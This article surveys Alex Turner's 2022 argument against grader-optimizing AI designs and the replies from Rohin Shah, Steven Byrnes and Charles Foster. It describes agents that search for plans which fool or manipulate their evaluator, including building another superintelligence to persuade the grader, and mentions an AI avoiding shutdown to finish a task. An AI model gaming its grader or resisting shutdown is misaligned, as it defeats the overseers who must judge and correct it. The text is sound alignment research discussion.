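# Alex Turner's 2022 argument against grader optimization and the replies to it

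## What grader optimization is and which proposals it describes

Grader optimization is a way of motivating an AI system in which the system looks for plans that some evaluator will score highly, with the high score itself as its goal. Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In late 2022 he argued that nobody should build a capable system this way, because it would look for plans that fool the evaluator. He preferred an agent that values the intended goal directly. Rohin Shah, Steven Byrnes and other alignment researchers replied that giving an agent the right values raises much the same problems, and that the two designs are hard to distinguish.

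Turner made his case in three posts on the discussion forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative reader for LessWrong, lists *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, co-written with Garrett Baker, under 18 November 2022, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* under 26 November, and *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* under 29 November. Turner wrote the second post to make the same points again, because he had asked several readers what they took from the first and decided that it had not made them clear. The third explains why an agent that values the goal itself should avoid the problem.

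### The actor and the grader

Turner's running example is an AI that should make an enormous number of diamonds. A common way of designing such a system splits it in two. An actor proposes plans and carries them out. A grader assigns each plan a score, in this case an estimate of how many diamonds it would produce. The grader could be a person, a simulation of a person, a learned model or a formula. The actor's aim is then

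argmax over plans *p* of Grader(*p*)

which means: of all the plans *p*, pick the one with the highest score.

This design divides alignment into two jobs. Outer alignment means finding a good enough grader, and inner alignment means training the actor to aim at plans the grader scores highly. Turner's objection applies even if inner alignment goes perfectly, because the resulting actor aims for a high score from the grader rather than for diamonds. A plan that makes diamonds tends to score well, but a plan can also score well through a flaw in the grader. If the grader is a simulated person, a plan might include a passage that confuses him so much that he returns an absurdly high number. Such a plan is called an adversarial input, and it may be the best plan by the actor's standard.

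One part of the system searches for plans that would fool the other part, the grader, which must still judge them correctly. Turner thinks this is a bad way to build anything, even when the grader isn't fooled, because the designers are running a computation that works against them.

He also noticed that a simpler goal doesn't make the problem easier. Planting flowers, moving a single strawberry and playing tic-tac-toe are all simple goals, yet he expected a superintelligent actor planning over the whole world to beat the grader in each case. He took this as a sign that the problem comes from the design and has little to do with how complicated human values are. He was about 95 percent confident that no one will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident of the same for a grader reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal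 estimates, and he ran no experiment to support them.

### Which use of a grader Turner attacks

Turner's argument does not concern two other uses of graders in AI safety, though many readers took him to be objecting to graders in general.

In training, the grade changes the agent. For example, a designer watches a robot move around a room and gives it a reward of +1 whenever it touches a diamond. The learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely. Whether the agent ends up wanting high grades is a separate question. Turner did not object to rewards of this kind, and his own sketch of a diamond-making AI relies on them.

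The other is tampering, where an agent breaks into the machine that computes its score and rewrites the grader. A well-known fix is to have the agent judge every possible future with its current grader, so that it gains nothing by rewriting the grader. This doesn't solve Turner's problem, because a plan can fool the current grader. The problem can arise even when the grader doesn't exist and so can't be tampered with. For example, an agent could aim at plans that Albert Einstein would have rated highly after thinking about them for a while.

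Turner objects to trained agents that plan *in order to* get a high output from the grader. This could still be confused with ordinary planning, since nearly anyone who plans rates some options along the way. On 26 December 2022 he clarified in the first post that grader optimization refers only to cases where the grader's output is the main or only quantity that the actor optimizes.

His example is a man deciding what to do with his brother today. The man thinks of five plans and picks the one that sounds the most fun. He has used a grader, but he isn't a grader-optimizer, because what he wants is for the two of them to have fun. Now suppose his only goal in life were to find and execute the plan that he would *rate* as most fun. Then he would gladly take a plan that tricked him into a high rating, even if the day itself turned out dull. (Critics would later question whether this definition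 separates agents that anyone could tell apart in practice.)

A reader pointed out that a grader could give a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and 0 to every other plan. Maximizing that score is perfectly safe. Turner agreed, and further limited his claim to plans that the designers could not have specified themselves. This weakens his argument only slightly, since such plans are most of the reason for wanting a very capable AI.

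### The proposals

Turner meant the argument to rule out several existing ideas, at least in some of their forms.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents, which he explains with a human overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano hoped that mistakes would be mild under this arrangement, so that if Hugh were apathetic, Arthur would become lackadaisical rather than hostile. He also anticipated Turner's later objection that Hugh might overrate an action he doesn't understand, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find it. He suggested making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur would not search for Hugh's errors unless Hugh approved of the search.

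Turner grants that choosing among single actions is a much smaller search than choosing among whole plans, and he expects little trouble of this kind when there are only a few possible actions. But an action might be a three-paragraph message in English, and he argues that there are enough possible messages of that length for some to exploit Hugh badly, and that a smart Arthur would find them.

In approval-based amplification, a human overseer answers questions with the help of an AI model, and the two together should judge better than the human could alone. Training pushes the model towards outputs that the assisted human approves of, the improved model becomes the new assistant, and the cycle repeats. Turner objects to the scheme only where its designers intend the finished agent to care about the overseer's ratings for their own sake. The same training could in principle produce an agent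 with some other motive, and his argument would not apply to that agent.

With indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the designers describe a procedure for working out what is good rather than trying to write it down themselves. In the version given in *Indirect decision theory*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, the utility of a possible world is how good the author would judge that world to be after an idealized process of reflection, and a powerful AI should choose the action with the highest expected utility. Christiano (2012) set out a precise goal of this type in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. To his knowledge, it was the first that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

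Turner argues that an AI that looks for plans an idealized judge would score highly is still optimizing for the score, however wise the judge is. Some possible plan may get a high score from even a very wise judge for a bad reason. He doesn't count an AI that simply has human values as a grader-optimizer, nor an AI that works out which program a wise and altruistic branch of humanity would recommend, runs that program and shuts itself off. He thought the second idea had no real chance of working in time.

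The last design is exhaustive search, and its standard model is AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent considers every possible sequence of actions, predicts where each one leads, evaluates the result and takes the best. It doesn't need to crave a high score in any psychological sense. Turner included this design because choosing the highest-scoring of all possible plans exposes the evaluation function to every possible adversarial input. Suppose the function predicts the world a hundred years ahead and counts the diamonds. The winning plan may make many diamonds exist briefly in that year, exploit an error in the prediction, or produce something that the diamond-detecting formula wrongly counts. If instead a group of enhanced humans spends 5,000 years thinking about each plan before scoring it, the contents of some plans will impair their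 thinking and get them to write down an enormous number.

Turner accepts that evaluation functions might exist which are safe to maximize over everything. He just doesn't expect anyone to find them.

### The optimizer's curse

The underlying statistical idea is the optimizer's curse. If someone scores several options with some error and picks the highest scorer, its score will tend to be too high, because an error that raises an option's score also makes it more likely to be picked. The effect grows with the number of options.

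An invented example shows how fast the error in the top score grows with the number of plans. Suppose every plan is worth 0, and the grader's score for each has a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score is then entirely error, and it averages about 0.85 with 3 plans, 3.24 with 1,000 and 4.86 with a million.

Errors of this well-behaved kind are not enough to support Turner's conclusion. Suppose that the true worth of plans also varies, with the same standard deviation as the errors. Then, on average, half of the winner's score reflects its true worth, which is about 2.3 with 1,000 plans and about 3.4 with a million. So searching more plans still tends to find a better one, even though the score overstates how good it is.

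The result changes if a few plans fool the grader completely. Suppose one plan in a million does, and scores 1,000. An agent that samples 3 plans at random has about 3 chances in a million of finding such a plan. An agent that samples a million has about a 63 percent chance, and one that samples ten million will almost surely find at least one, which will outscore every ordinary plan. A capable actor that understands how the grader works can instead design a plan to exploit the flaw, which is much faster than sampling at random. This is why Turner isn't reassured by the common observation that evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with one, which may be true of ordinary plans but not of plans designed to defeat the evaluation.

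A Bayesian remedy for the ordinary optimizer's curse is to discount high scores according to how noisy they are. In the example where merit and error vary equally, this means halving every score. But a plan that scored 1,000 by fooling the grader would still have 500. The correction only works if its assumptions about the errors are right, and a wide search will find plans for which they are wrong.

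Turner also considered agents that search less hard, either by accepting any plan that scores above a high threshold or by drawing at random from the top few percent of some collection of plans. He worried that many plans above the threshold would involve building a dangerous superintelligence, and he could not see which collection would consist mostly of plans that make real diamonds.

The curse isn't deadly in ordinary life. If Turner is choosing among three research directions for next month and is grumpy when he thinks about the best one, he may pass it over and lose some time. The harm is limited because he considers few plans and isn't trying to find the one that would most mislead him.

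### Shard theory

Turner's confidence that an agent could work in some other way came from shard theory, a research programme he was pursuing with Quintin Pope on how reinforcement forms values in people and AI systems. Its basic unit is the shard, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. Turner uses "value" to mean such an influence. Someone who values doing well at school has something in their head that, in a range of situations, favours actions and plans that lead to learning and good grades. This view rests on a claim Turner had made before the three posts, that reward shapes an agent without automatically becoming the agent's goal. When a reward arrives, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and those computations may have been about diamonds rather than reward. If that is right, a designer can use a grader throughout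 training and still end up with an agent that doesn't care about the grader's evaluations.

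## Turner's case for agents that value the goal itself

Turner explains the difference between wanting high scores and valuing the goal with a parable about a boy who has been goofing off at school. His mother wants him to take his education seriously, and Turner supposes that she can choose what he cares about. She could make him care intensely about doing whatever *she would evaluate as* working hard and behaving well, in which case Turner calls him evaluation-child. Or she could make him care about working hard and behaving well, in which case Turner calls him value-child.

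Each day, evaluation-child thinks up some plans and uses a mental model of his mother to give each one a mark for hard work and a mark for behaviour. He picks the plan with the highest total. Value-child predicts what would happen under each plan and drops any in which he wouldn't be working hard.

At first the two boys act alike. Then evaluation-child gets a little smarter and notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher. She unconsciously overrates days that he spends near the gym teacher, so he goes there more often and works a bit less. Later he understands her judgement well enough to look for exploits. He finds that if he writes a strange string of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of her returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He only wants a high rating, so he has no reason not to do this.

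The problem gets worse if the boy becomes superintelligent. He could persuade the model of his mother to return the largest number possible, or he could build another superintelligence to persuade it for him. Turner expects the second route to be far more common among the top-scoring plans if it takes fewer steps, because the remaining steps can then be anything. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 10 possible actions at every step, all plans are equally long, and there is only one way to carry out each route. If persuading her takes 50 steps and building the AI takes 40, then ten billion (10^10) times as many plans involve building the AI, so even if he chose at random among the top-scoring plans, he would almost certainly build it.

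Value-child has no reason to write the symbols on the blackboard, because writing them isn't hard work. He also tries to keep his values from changing, because he would work less if he stopped valuing hard work. Turner doesn't claim that a superintelligent value-child would turn out well, only that this particular problem wouldn't be the cause if he turned out badly.

Turner's conclusion about evaluation-child follows from what the child wants, provided that the exploits exist and he can find them. In the case of value-child, Turner assumes that caring about hard work can be something other than caring about a rating of it. Some readers doubted this, and Turner replied in *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* with a detailed story about value-child's first day at school with his new values.

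His friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will still be thinking about the game in Mr. Buck's math class. This activates his hard-work shard, and his brain traces the expected distraction back to the conversation and sets a subgoal of getting away. He notices only some discomfort and a wish for an excuse to leave. He asks a boy called Steven about problem 3 of the homework and starts walking away. He came up with a plan he would rate highly because he wanted to pay attention in class, not because he was looking for a plan he would rate highly. Turner calls the story speculative. It describes how such a mind could work but gives no evidence that brains or trained networks work that way.

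### Pink diamonds and white diamonds

Turner thinks that describing evaluation-child's trouble as an ordinary case of Goodhart's law misses what goes wrong. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Under that description, the mother's opinion is a rough proxy for hard work, and a better proxy would do better.

Turner imagines two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. He then compares the lover of white diamonds with an AI aligned to *evaluations* of how many diamonds a plan produces, and expects that the person would make diamonds but the AI wouldn't.

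Turner finds it too vague to reply that pink diamonds are closer to white diamonds than evaluations are, and wants to know what each agent would do, step by step. The lover of pink diamonds needs plans that end with diamonds in the world, while the AI needs plans that end with a high score and will make diamonds only as long as that is a good way to get one. Turner compares the AI to a superintelligent sociopath who cares only about toasters, in a world arranged so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds. Such an arrangement might be possible, but he thinks it would be deeply unwise to try.

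The example makes it plausible that some differences in goals are harmless while others are disastrous. It is weaker evidence about how an AI's values would turn out after training, because Turner stipulates that both fanatics want diamonds.

### Why even simple goals are hard to grade

Suppose an AI's task is to pick five flowers, and its designers know what a flower is. If the AI aims to make them judge that it has picked five, a plan that has nothing to do with flowers may convince them more strongly than any honest plan.

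The grader has to judge the highest-scoring plan correctly. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 10^100 plans that are 100 steps long. If the grader overrates one of them by enough, and the actor can find it, the actor will choose it over plans that would achieve the goal. Simplifying the goal doesn't reduce the number of plans or make a human judge harder to manipulate.

This is why Turner is confident that nobody will train a secure grader. He adds that training one would be unwise even if it were possible, because he thinks other designs don't need one.

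He also thinks the design breaks a more general rule, Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, which holds that an advanced AI should be designed so that it and its human operators never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, the designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to defend it. They may still keep the AI off the internet as a fallback, but the plan shouldn't depend on that. One reason for the principle is that an AI searching for a way out may consider strategies that nobody imagined. Another is that even a failed search wastes computing power.

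Turner applies this rule to the actor and the grader inside a single AI. He also uses it to answer the worry that an agent that considers every plan would outcompete one that doesn't. An exhaustive search includes ideas designed to manipulate whoever thinks about them, so the agent has to work to protect its judgement from its own search. An agent that doesn't consider those ideas can put that effort into something useful.

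But the principle doesn't by itself show that valuing the goal is safe. Arbital calls putting it into practice a major open problem, because useful searches tend to contain harmful ones. A sufficiently smart agent looking for ways to fetch coffee will also look for ways to avoid being shut down before it gets there, and this can happen even when the agent really values coffee.

### The repairs Turner rejects

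In an appendix to the first post, Turner goes through several ways of rescuing the actor and grader.

Turner doubts that designers could keep the actor from exploiting the grader by making both more intelligent in step. This approach assumes that evaluation is easier than generation, which he denies for plans designed to defeat the grader. He suspects that a human-level grader already couldn't withstand a human-level actor whose only goal was a high rating, and he sees no reason for this to improve as both get smarter.

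Punishing the actor for considering the grader's weaknesses would require the designers to read the actor's thoughts, which is itself a hard problem, and the actor might also fool the exploit detector. Giving every suspicious-looking plan a terrible score doesn't help either, because the designers would need a rule for suspicion that works on all possible plans, which is the problem they started with.

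A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above some threshold, which puts it in much the same position as evaluation-child when he chose at random among the plans with top marks. Capping the score at 1 would let some good plans reach the maximum, but Turner thinks many bad plans would reach it too.

A quantilizer draws at random from the top few percent of some collection of plans, and Turner also asks what percentage would be right. In an invented example, a million plans include 1,000 good ones and 100 that fool the grader into giving them the highest scores. A draw from the top 10,000 picks a fooling plan 1 percent of the time and a good plan 10 percent of the time. A draw from the top 1,000 picks a fooling plan 10 percent of the time, and a draw from the top 100 always does. Being choosier therefore helps at first but eventually guarantees a fooling plan, and the designers don't know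 when it stops helping.

Turner's reply to quantilizing is the least conclusive of these. He mostly asks questions, and the only collection of plans he mentions is the set of all plans, weighted equally. A collection of plans that people would ordinarily come up with should contain far fewer that fool the grader, but drawing from it may not achieve much that people couldn't achieve themselves.

### Values can be imperfect

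Value-child's values will also have flaws, so it isn't obvious why he should do better than a flawed grader. Turner addresses this question in the third post, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, using the example of a person who values candy.

Turner describes the person's mind as a policy π: C → A, a function from mental contexts C to actions A. The candy value is part of what computes this function, and it might consist of thousands of small rules. One makes the person grab candy when it is in the middle of their view. Another makes them plan to get candy if hunger is above 50, blood sugar is below 6 and the plan they have in mind could lead to candy. A third makes them salivate if they hear the word "candy" while hunger is above 20.

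The person would still value candy if the third rule were deleted, if it responded to "sweets" instead, or if some of the thresholds shifted. But if someone swapped the concept of candy for that of a flower, the person would eat flowers when hungry. The candy value also has to influence what the person does in enough of the situations they actually get into. Within those limits, many different sets of rules amount to valuing candy, just as a student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning can both do well at school.

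Charles Foster, one of the readers Turner thanks, pointed out that this also has a drawback. If a value can be active in some contexts and inactive in others, an AI that has the right value in training may not apply it in a new situation where its designers wanted it to.

Turner next claims that values guide the search rather than serve as its target. He calls "maximizing my candy value" a type error, a programming term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing. The candy value influences decisions differently depending on the context, and it needn't produce a number that could be maximized. Someone could still pick a number, such as how strongly the relevant neurons fire, and search for whatever maximizes it. Turner expects they would probably find some bizarre stimulus rather than a life full of candy.

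Turner thinks a value would also break under the kind of search that breaks a grader, but he argues that a person who values candy doesn't run that search. They use their knowledge and planning ability to get candy, and no part of them searches for the strangest input that would set off the candy rules.

This step relies on shard theory more than the other steps do. Turner's definition implies that a value needn't be a quantity, but it doesn't establish whether a very capable AI would keep treating its values this way. That depends on what training produces, and Turner had no such AI to examine.

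### How an agent avoids fooling itself

An agent that considers many plans could still come across one that fools it. Turner's answer depends on the agent being reflective, meaning it can predict the effects of its own thinking. Choosing what to think about next is a decision, so the agent's values influence it too.

Suppose that a diamond-valuing AI could examine a plan that involves simulating a hostile superintelligence. If it went through the plan in detail, the simulated superintelligence would trick it into believing that the plan yields a fantastic number of diamonds. Turner gives the AI two evaluations:

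- eval(*evaluate the deceptive plan*) = −1
- eval(*the deceptive plan*) = INT_MAX, the largest number the program can store

The −1 is the AI's estimate of what will happen if it spends time on this plan. It expects to be tricked and end up with fewer diamonds. The enormous number is what it would conclude *after* being tricked. Suppose it also expects a gain of 50 from working on better ways to synthesize diamonds (the 50 is invented). Because 50 is higher than −1, it works on synthesis and never carries out the evaluation that would have returned the enormous number.

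An exhaustive search has no such protection, because it evaluates every plan without first checking whether it should. A grader-optimizer may well foresee that a plan would trick the grader, but the enormous score gives it a reason to go ahead.

For this to work, the AI has to recognize the danger from a rough description, before it has thought the plan through. People can sometimes do this. Turner describes a man who is kind except when he is with his wife in one particular vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this about himself and isn't already there, he can stay away and try to fix the problem. If he didn't know, he would have no reason to stay away, just as an AI that failed to recognize a deceptive plan in advance would have no reason to avoid it. Turner accepts that the AI may make such mistakes, but he expects them to be rare and mostly small because the AI is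 trying to avoid them, whereas a grader-optimizer looks for the largest error it can find.

In a footnote, Turner imagines Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, objecting that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, so the optimizer's curse might come back as the AI improves itself. Turner replies that an AI that cares about diamonds doesn't want to become "smart" in a way that makes it delude itself, since that would mean fewer diamonds. The imagined Soares answers that the AI then has to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner partly agrees, but he thinks the AI would have advantages that human designers lack, and he expects it to succeed. His prediction is about an agent that nobody had built, and he admitted that he didn't yet have satisfying pseudocode for one.

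If Turner is right about reflection, a common simplification in alignment research has made the problem harder. Researchers often studied a diamond-maker that couldn't reflect on its own thinking and that chose the best of all possible plans, hoping this case would be easier. Turner argues that it may be impossible to solve, because the simplification removes the ability that lets a real agent avoid deceptive plans. He also denies that real intelligence gets closer to exhaustive search as it improves.

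### What Turner concedes

Value-child can still be fooled. A commenter, tailcalled, imagined him reading some popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and dying after he asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen and that it would be an example of the optimizer's curse, since value-child picked a plan he had overrated. His defence is that value-child wasn't looking for a plan he would overrate, which may be true of the boy's motives but doesn't make the operation safer.

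Turner also accepts that value-child could be fooled by somebody who controls what he sees and wants him to slack off. One part of a mind can also fool another. A shard that values luxury goods might try to win the altruistic shard's support for buying a golden laptop by emphasizing that the purchase stimulates the economy and so helps people. Turner thinks this is what people usually call motivated reasoning. He expects it to disappear once an agent is smart enough for its values to reach an agreement, but he doesn't show how they would.

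Someone objected that an agent with slightly wrong values is, from a human point of view, searching for plans where its values and ours differ. Turner answered that this wouldn't be the optimizer's curse, and that it usually isn't true anyway. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for ways to exploit the difference. But in his largest concession, he agreed that an AI that values paperclips, in a world of humans who value love, would systematically choose plans that are bad for humans. If such an AI were superintelligent and didn't care about people at all, he expected it to kill everyone, and it could do so without fooling itself about whether its plans would produce paperclips.

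## The critics' case that instilled values fail in the same way

Rohin Shah's objection starts from the case Turner conceded, in which an AI pursues the wrong thing without fooling itself. Shah argued that something has to select a capable AI's plans very strongly, whatever goes on inside it. In nearly every alignment proposal he thought might help, people supply information about what is good, which influences the plans the AI picks. If this goes slightly wrong, the AI will pick plans that are excellent for a slightly different purpose.

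Evaluation-child fails by tricking the evaluator. But value-child's mother also had to instil her values in him, and Turner assumed she could. Shah asked why she wouldn't end up with an "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

Shah thought Turner's point about graders was important, but he disputed the conclusion that designers should therefore instill values in an agent instead. That conclusion would require comparing the risk that an agent tricks its evaluator with the risk that an agent has the wrong values, and he thought Turner had considered only the first.

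The fact that a realistic agent considers only two or three plans didn't reassure Shah either, because something must have selected those plans. If the AI sticks to plans much like ones people have already tried, it will be safer for a while, but eventually people will want new plans from it. If its values select the plans, someone still has to explain how it got the right values. If nothing selects strongly, the AI probably isn't very capable.

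Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. He argued that people go on loving their mothers for more than an hour, even though their values keep shifting a little. He also imagined having a shard that controlled all his decisions whenever he saw a certain QR code and did nothing the rest of the time. He expected his life would turn out much the same.

Shah worried that training could strengthen the wrong values, though he hadn't claimed that values must be perfect. Suppose a trainer rewards an AI for making diamonds when it has only made pictures of them. The AI now has a shard that favours plans for making pictures. Or suppose the AI made real diamonds while thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". The trainer has judged the result correctly but still strengthened the wrong thought, and later the AI fills the universe with clear quartz. Turner had argued that shards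 do the optimizing and that nothing optimizes against them. This didn't reassure Shah, because a shard that favours quartz will optimize for it.

Turner's examples make it plausible that a value can survive some damage once an agent has it, but they don't show how often training would produce the right value. Another reader doubted even that a value could survive damage. He worried that strengthening an agent's candy shard a little might suddenly make the agent want to kill everyone and take their candy. Turner agreed that such abrupt changes would occur and called them a key source of danger, but he thought many other changes would be harmless and wanted to find out which were which.

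### Shah and Foster

Charles Foster thought Shah was confusing how the finished agent should think with how to get an agent that thinks that way. Turner's posts were about the first question. Foster argued that training can go wrong under either design, but only a grader-optimizer has a reason to fool the grader even when training succeeds.

At first Foster went further, saying that a grader-optimizer works against its own interests and ought to drop the design if it thought about it. Shah answered that an agent that only wants high scores may have no reason to consider a high score a mistake. AIXI, for example, wouldn't do better by its own standards if it stopped caring about its reward signal. Foster conceded that he had claimed too much.

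Shah also thought that a reflective values-executor has a similar problem. An AI that values diamonds might find a way to save energy that leaves some impurities in the stones. If it runs fleets of factories, even a 0.001 percent improvement is worth a lot, so it has to work out how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. Its planning could be described as a search for errors in its concept of a diamond. Foster replied that the AI would try to avoid those errors. It might accept 99.9 percent purity only after finding a way to commit itself to going no lower, because it could foresee where a series of small concessions would lead.

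Shah granted this for the AI considered alone, but he wanted to compare whole systems, including the people who build the AI. These people work hard to get the AI's values right, while the AI looks for plans that do well by the values it actually has, including plans those people would hate. Foster objected that the AI has no interest in widening the gap between its values and theirs. Shah then rewrote Foster's paragraph to be about a grader-optimizer and asked which part had become false. A grader-optimizer just wants high scores, and it doesn't particularly want to widen the gap between those scores and real diamonds either.

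Shah challenged Foster to tell a story in which a grader-optimizer causes a disaster and for which Shah couldn't find a matching story about a values-executor. The story had to end in a bad outcome, not just with an agent that "cared" about the wrong thing. As an illustration, Shah imagined a grader-optimizer called Bob who hacks his brain so that he feels he has lots of diamonds. In the matching story, Bob is a values-executor who was looking at diamonds whenever he was rewarded, so he learned to value the *sight* of diamonds and hacks his brain to see them.

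Foster answered by setting out his view in full. He cared most about which consideration an agent's decisions depend on, since this determines what it will do in new situations. In the video game CoinRun, an agent that has learned to go for the coin will still do so if someone moves it. An agent that has learned to head for the right-hand corner won't. He then asked what has to go right in each design:

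- A grader-optimizer needs an actor whose decisions depend on what the grader would conclude, and it also needs a grader that the actor can't fool with any plan it can imagine.
- A values-executor needs an actor whose decisions depend on whether a plan will produce diamonds.

The actor needs a correct concept, whether of the grader or of diamonds, and Foster saw no particular reason why the concept of diamonds should be harder to teach. The concept doesn't have to be foolproof. Someone might still trick a values-executor into making cubic zirconia, but the AI would be trying not to be tricked, so the designers could leave it to improve its own judgement.

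Shah accepted nearly all of this. He agreed that if one approach has two problems and another has only one of them, that is usually a good reason to prefer the second. But he thought both problems arose because people can't accurately evaluate the plans an AI produces. A trainer who can't evaluate plans will probably reward some that came from the wrong values, and so will fail to instil the right ones. Instilling the right values therefore requires the ability to evaluate plans, and a trainer with that ability already has a robust grader.

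Another reader had expressed the case for Turner's view as a sum. If instilling a goal has difficulty *d*₁ and building a robust grader has difficulty *d*₂, then making a values-executor has difficulty *d*₁ and making a grader-optimizer has difficulty *d*₁ + *d*₂. Shah replied that he would put *d*₂ close to zero once someone has dealt with *d*₁.

He called his argument very loose and pointed out a weakness in it. Evaluating plans 80 percent well might be enough to instil values, while a grader that an actor is trying to fool might need to do better than 99 percent. Turner made a related point in another discussion. A trainer has to give the right rewards only in situations that the AI actually experiences, and only until it is smart enough to steer its own training, whereas a robust grader has to be right about every plan the actor might come up with. A trainer who watches 10,000 attempts,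 for example, has 10,000 results to judge, most of which probably weren't designed to fool him.

This is a good reply to Shah as long as the AI isn't already trying to fool its trainer. One commenter thought the AI would do this by default. On that view, the mother would usually get a child with quite different values who behaves like value-child for as long as it suits him.

Foster suggested a different underlying difficulty, that of understanding the reasons behind an AI's decisions. A trainer who understood them could strengthen the right thoughts, even if the resulting plans were too complicated to judge. The same skill would make a grader-optimizer safer, since its operators could check whether it expected a high score only because it had found a way to trick the grader. Shah said that this counted as accurate evaluation in his sense, which requires an evaluation to be correct but doesn't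 require it to come from predicting the plan's consequences.

By this point they agreed on most things. Foster accepted that it wasn't obvious which design was more promising, as it hadn't been obvious to him, but he still leaned towards values-executors. He thought the operators of a grader-optimizer would always be restraining an agent that didn't want to be restrained. If they understood its thinking well enough to restrain it, he would rather they used that knowledge to make it want the right things.

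Shah disagreed mainly because we don't yet know what we want an AI to want. We might prefer it to follow a process we like, such as doing some scientific research and nothing else, or helping us do better philosophy. Foster had pointed out that a trainer doesn't need a precise definition of the goal, since people can teach an agent to do a backflip by rating its attempts. But the trainer must still decide to reward diamonds rather than sapphires. A human grader who isn't sure which are better can give the highest score to a plan that helps him find out. Shah expected some third kind of mind to suit such tasks best, but if he had to choose between grader-optimizers and agents with instilled values, he would choose grader-optimizers.

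### Graders that can refuse a plan

Steven Byrnes thought Turner's real objection was to simple graders, which never get updated and can't take into account whether a plan seems sketchy, yet have to judge an enormous range of strange plans. He argued that a more complicated grader could tolerate damage as well as Turner's candy value does. He imagined one that compares a plan with a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and takes a weighted average of the grades. Removing a few patterns would probably make no difference.

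Shah similarly argued that a grader could evaluate how a plan would affect the grader itself. If it can tell that a plan would lead to someone tricking or replacing it, it can give the plan a low score. A competent grader with access to the actor's reasoning could also reject any plan it couldn't oversee. The grader wouldn't have to be free of errors, as long as the actor couldn't exploit them.

Foster replied that a grader may well give a good score to a plan for improving the grader, but the actor wants the highest score available. It will therefore choose to improve the grader only if at least one such plan scores higher than *every* plan that tricks the grader. To use invented numbers, if the best improvement scores 900 and a single trick scores 1,000, the actor will choose the trick. Refusing plans that are too hard to oversee only works if the grader can recognize them, and an innocent-looking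 plan may leave its important decisions to a successor. Foster expected a sufficiently capable agent that was planning against its overseer to win, even if the overseer had read the plan and found nothing wrong.

Byrnes also had an objection that doesn't depend on how good the grader is. A designer wants diamonds as he understands them. Under Turner's approach the AI comes to value diamonds as *the AI* understands them, and under grader optimization it pursues diamonds as *the grader* understands them. Either understanding may differ from the designer's, and then he will see the AI exploiting an edge case, while an AI that values diamonds will think it has found a great new way to make them. Byrnes said that the conflict between designer and AI was still there but harder to see, because Turner's description leaves out the designer. Reflection doesn't help with this, since a reflective AI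 avoids what it considers a trick, and it may think a plan the designer would dread is a clever idea.

After talking with Byrnes, Turner blamed the apparent disagreement on his own unclear writing and added the 26 December clarification to his definition. The clarification answers the charge that he opposed graders in general, but it doesn't address the off-stage conflict, which can arise even without a grader.

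### The dispute over Turner's pseudocode

The clarified definition ran into trouble with Turner's own example of a values-executor. In an appendix to the third post, he had written some preliminary pseudocode for an agent that values diamonds. It works roughly as follows:

1. Start with a plan to do nothing, predict its consequences, and score them with a function called diamondShard.
2. Get five possible changes to the plan from the agent's model of the world.
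3. For each change, predict the consequences of the changed plan and score them with diamondShard.
4. Keep the change if the score is higher than the current one.
5. Carry out the plan, which may involve starting a different kind of search, and go back to step 2 if there is more to do.

(The code has a slip at step 3, where it predicts the consequences of the old plan, so it would never keep a change. Turner's comments in the code make his intention clear.)

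Shah was surprised, because this planner looked to him like the sort Turner had been warning against. The part that suggests changes and the loop that tests them together make up the actor, diamondShard is the grader, and the actor suggests changes only to raise the grader's output. If this planner is a grader-optimizer, then some grader-optimizers might work, and if it isn't, Shah wanted to know what Turner would have to change to make it one.

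Turner answered that the agent *uses* diamondShard without being interested in it. The agent would reject a plan to attack its diamond evaluator, because diamondShard would give that plan a low score. To make a grader-optimizer, he would replace diamondShard with a "diamondShardShard", which favours plans that make a separate diamond grader output a high number. That agent would look for weaknesses in the grader.

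Shah wrote both functions as queries to the agent's model of the world. diamondShard queries how many diamonds there will be, and diamondShardShard queries what the diamond grader will output. The rest of the loop stays the same, so the search is equally powerful in both agents. Each agent also relies on a model that could be wrong, and its safety depends on whether that model detects plans that would trick it. Shah thought the agent with diamondShardShard might work out fine if the diamond grader were good at detecting such plans.

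Turner replied that the rest of the loop would not stay the same, and he later apologized for leaving this out of his earlier answer. The rewards that give an agent its values also shape the plans that occur to it. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman grade plans differently, but they also come up with different plans, because they have spent years learning about different things. An agent rewarded for high grader outputs will have learned tricks for producing them, and it would suggest plans like studying the grader's code. Turner would be surprised if an agent rewarded for making diamonds suggested attacking its own judgement.

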